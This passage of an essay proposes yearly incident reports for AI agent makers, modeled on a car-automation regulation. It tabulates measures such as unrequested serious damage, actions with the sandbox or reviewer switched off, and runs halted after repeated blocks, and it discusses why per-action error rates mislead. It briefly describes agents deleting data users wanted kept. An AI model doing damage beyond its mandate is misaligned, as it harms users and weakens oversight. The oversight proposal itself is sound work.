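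The yearly report that Regulation 171 requires would be a reasonable model for reports on AI agents. The left column of the table lists what a carmaker must disclose to the authority, and the right column lists what an agent's maker could disclose.

| Carmaker | Agent maker |
|---|---|
| Crashes that caused injury or set off airbags | Serious damage that the user hadn't asked for |
| Distance driven with the system active | Actions taken in each permission mode |
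| Times the car took over because the driver didn't respond | Requests that expired because the user didn't answer |
| Times the system switched itself off | Runs that stopped after repeated blocks |
| Share of distance with the speed set above the limit | Share of actions with the sandbox or reviewer switched off |

Actions are a worse unit for measuring an agent's error rate than miles are for measuring a car's crash rate. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of which delete something, and one deletion is a mistake. Its error rate is 0.01% per action but 1% per deletion. If the next version reads twice as many files before doing the same work, the per-action rate roughly halves even though the agent does just as much damage. A useful count would therefore separate actions by the damage they can do, as a fair crash rate separates highways from city streets.

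Harm from AI agents is also harder to detect. A car's sensors register a collision, but a log of a deleted folder looks the same whether or not the user wanted it deleted. Makers would have to ask a random sample of users, or check which deletions people later tried to reverse, and either method would miss some of the damage. Tesla's crash data also have gaps, but NHTSA learned enough from them to obtain a recall.
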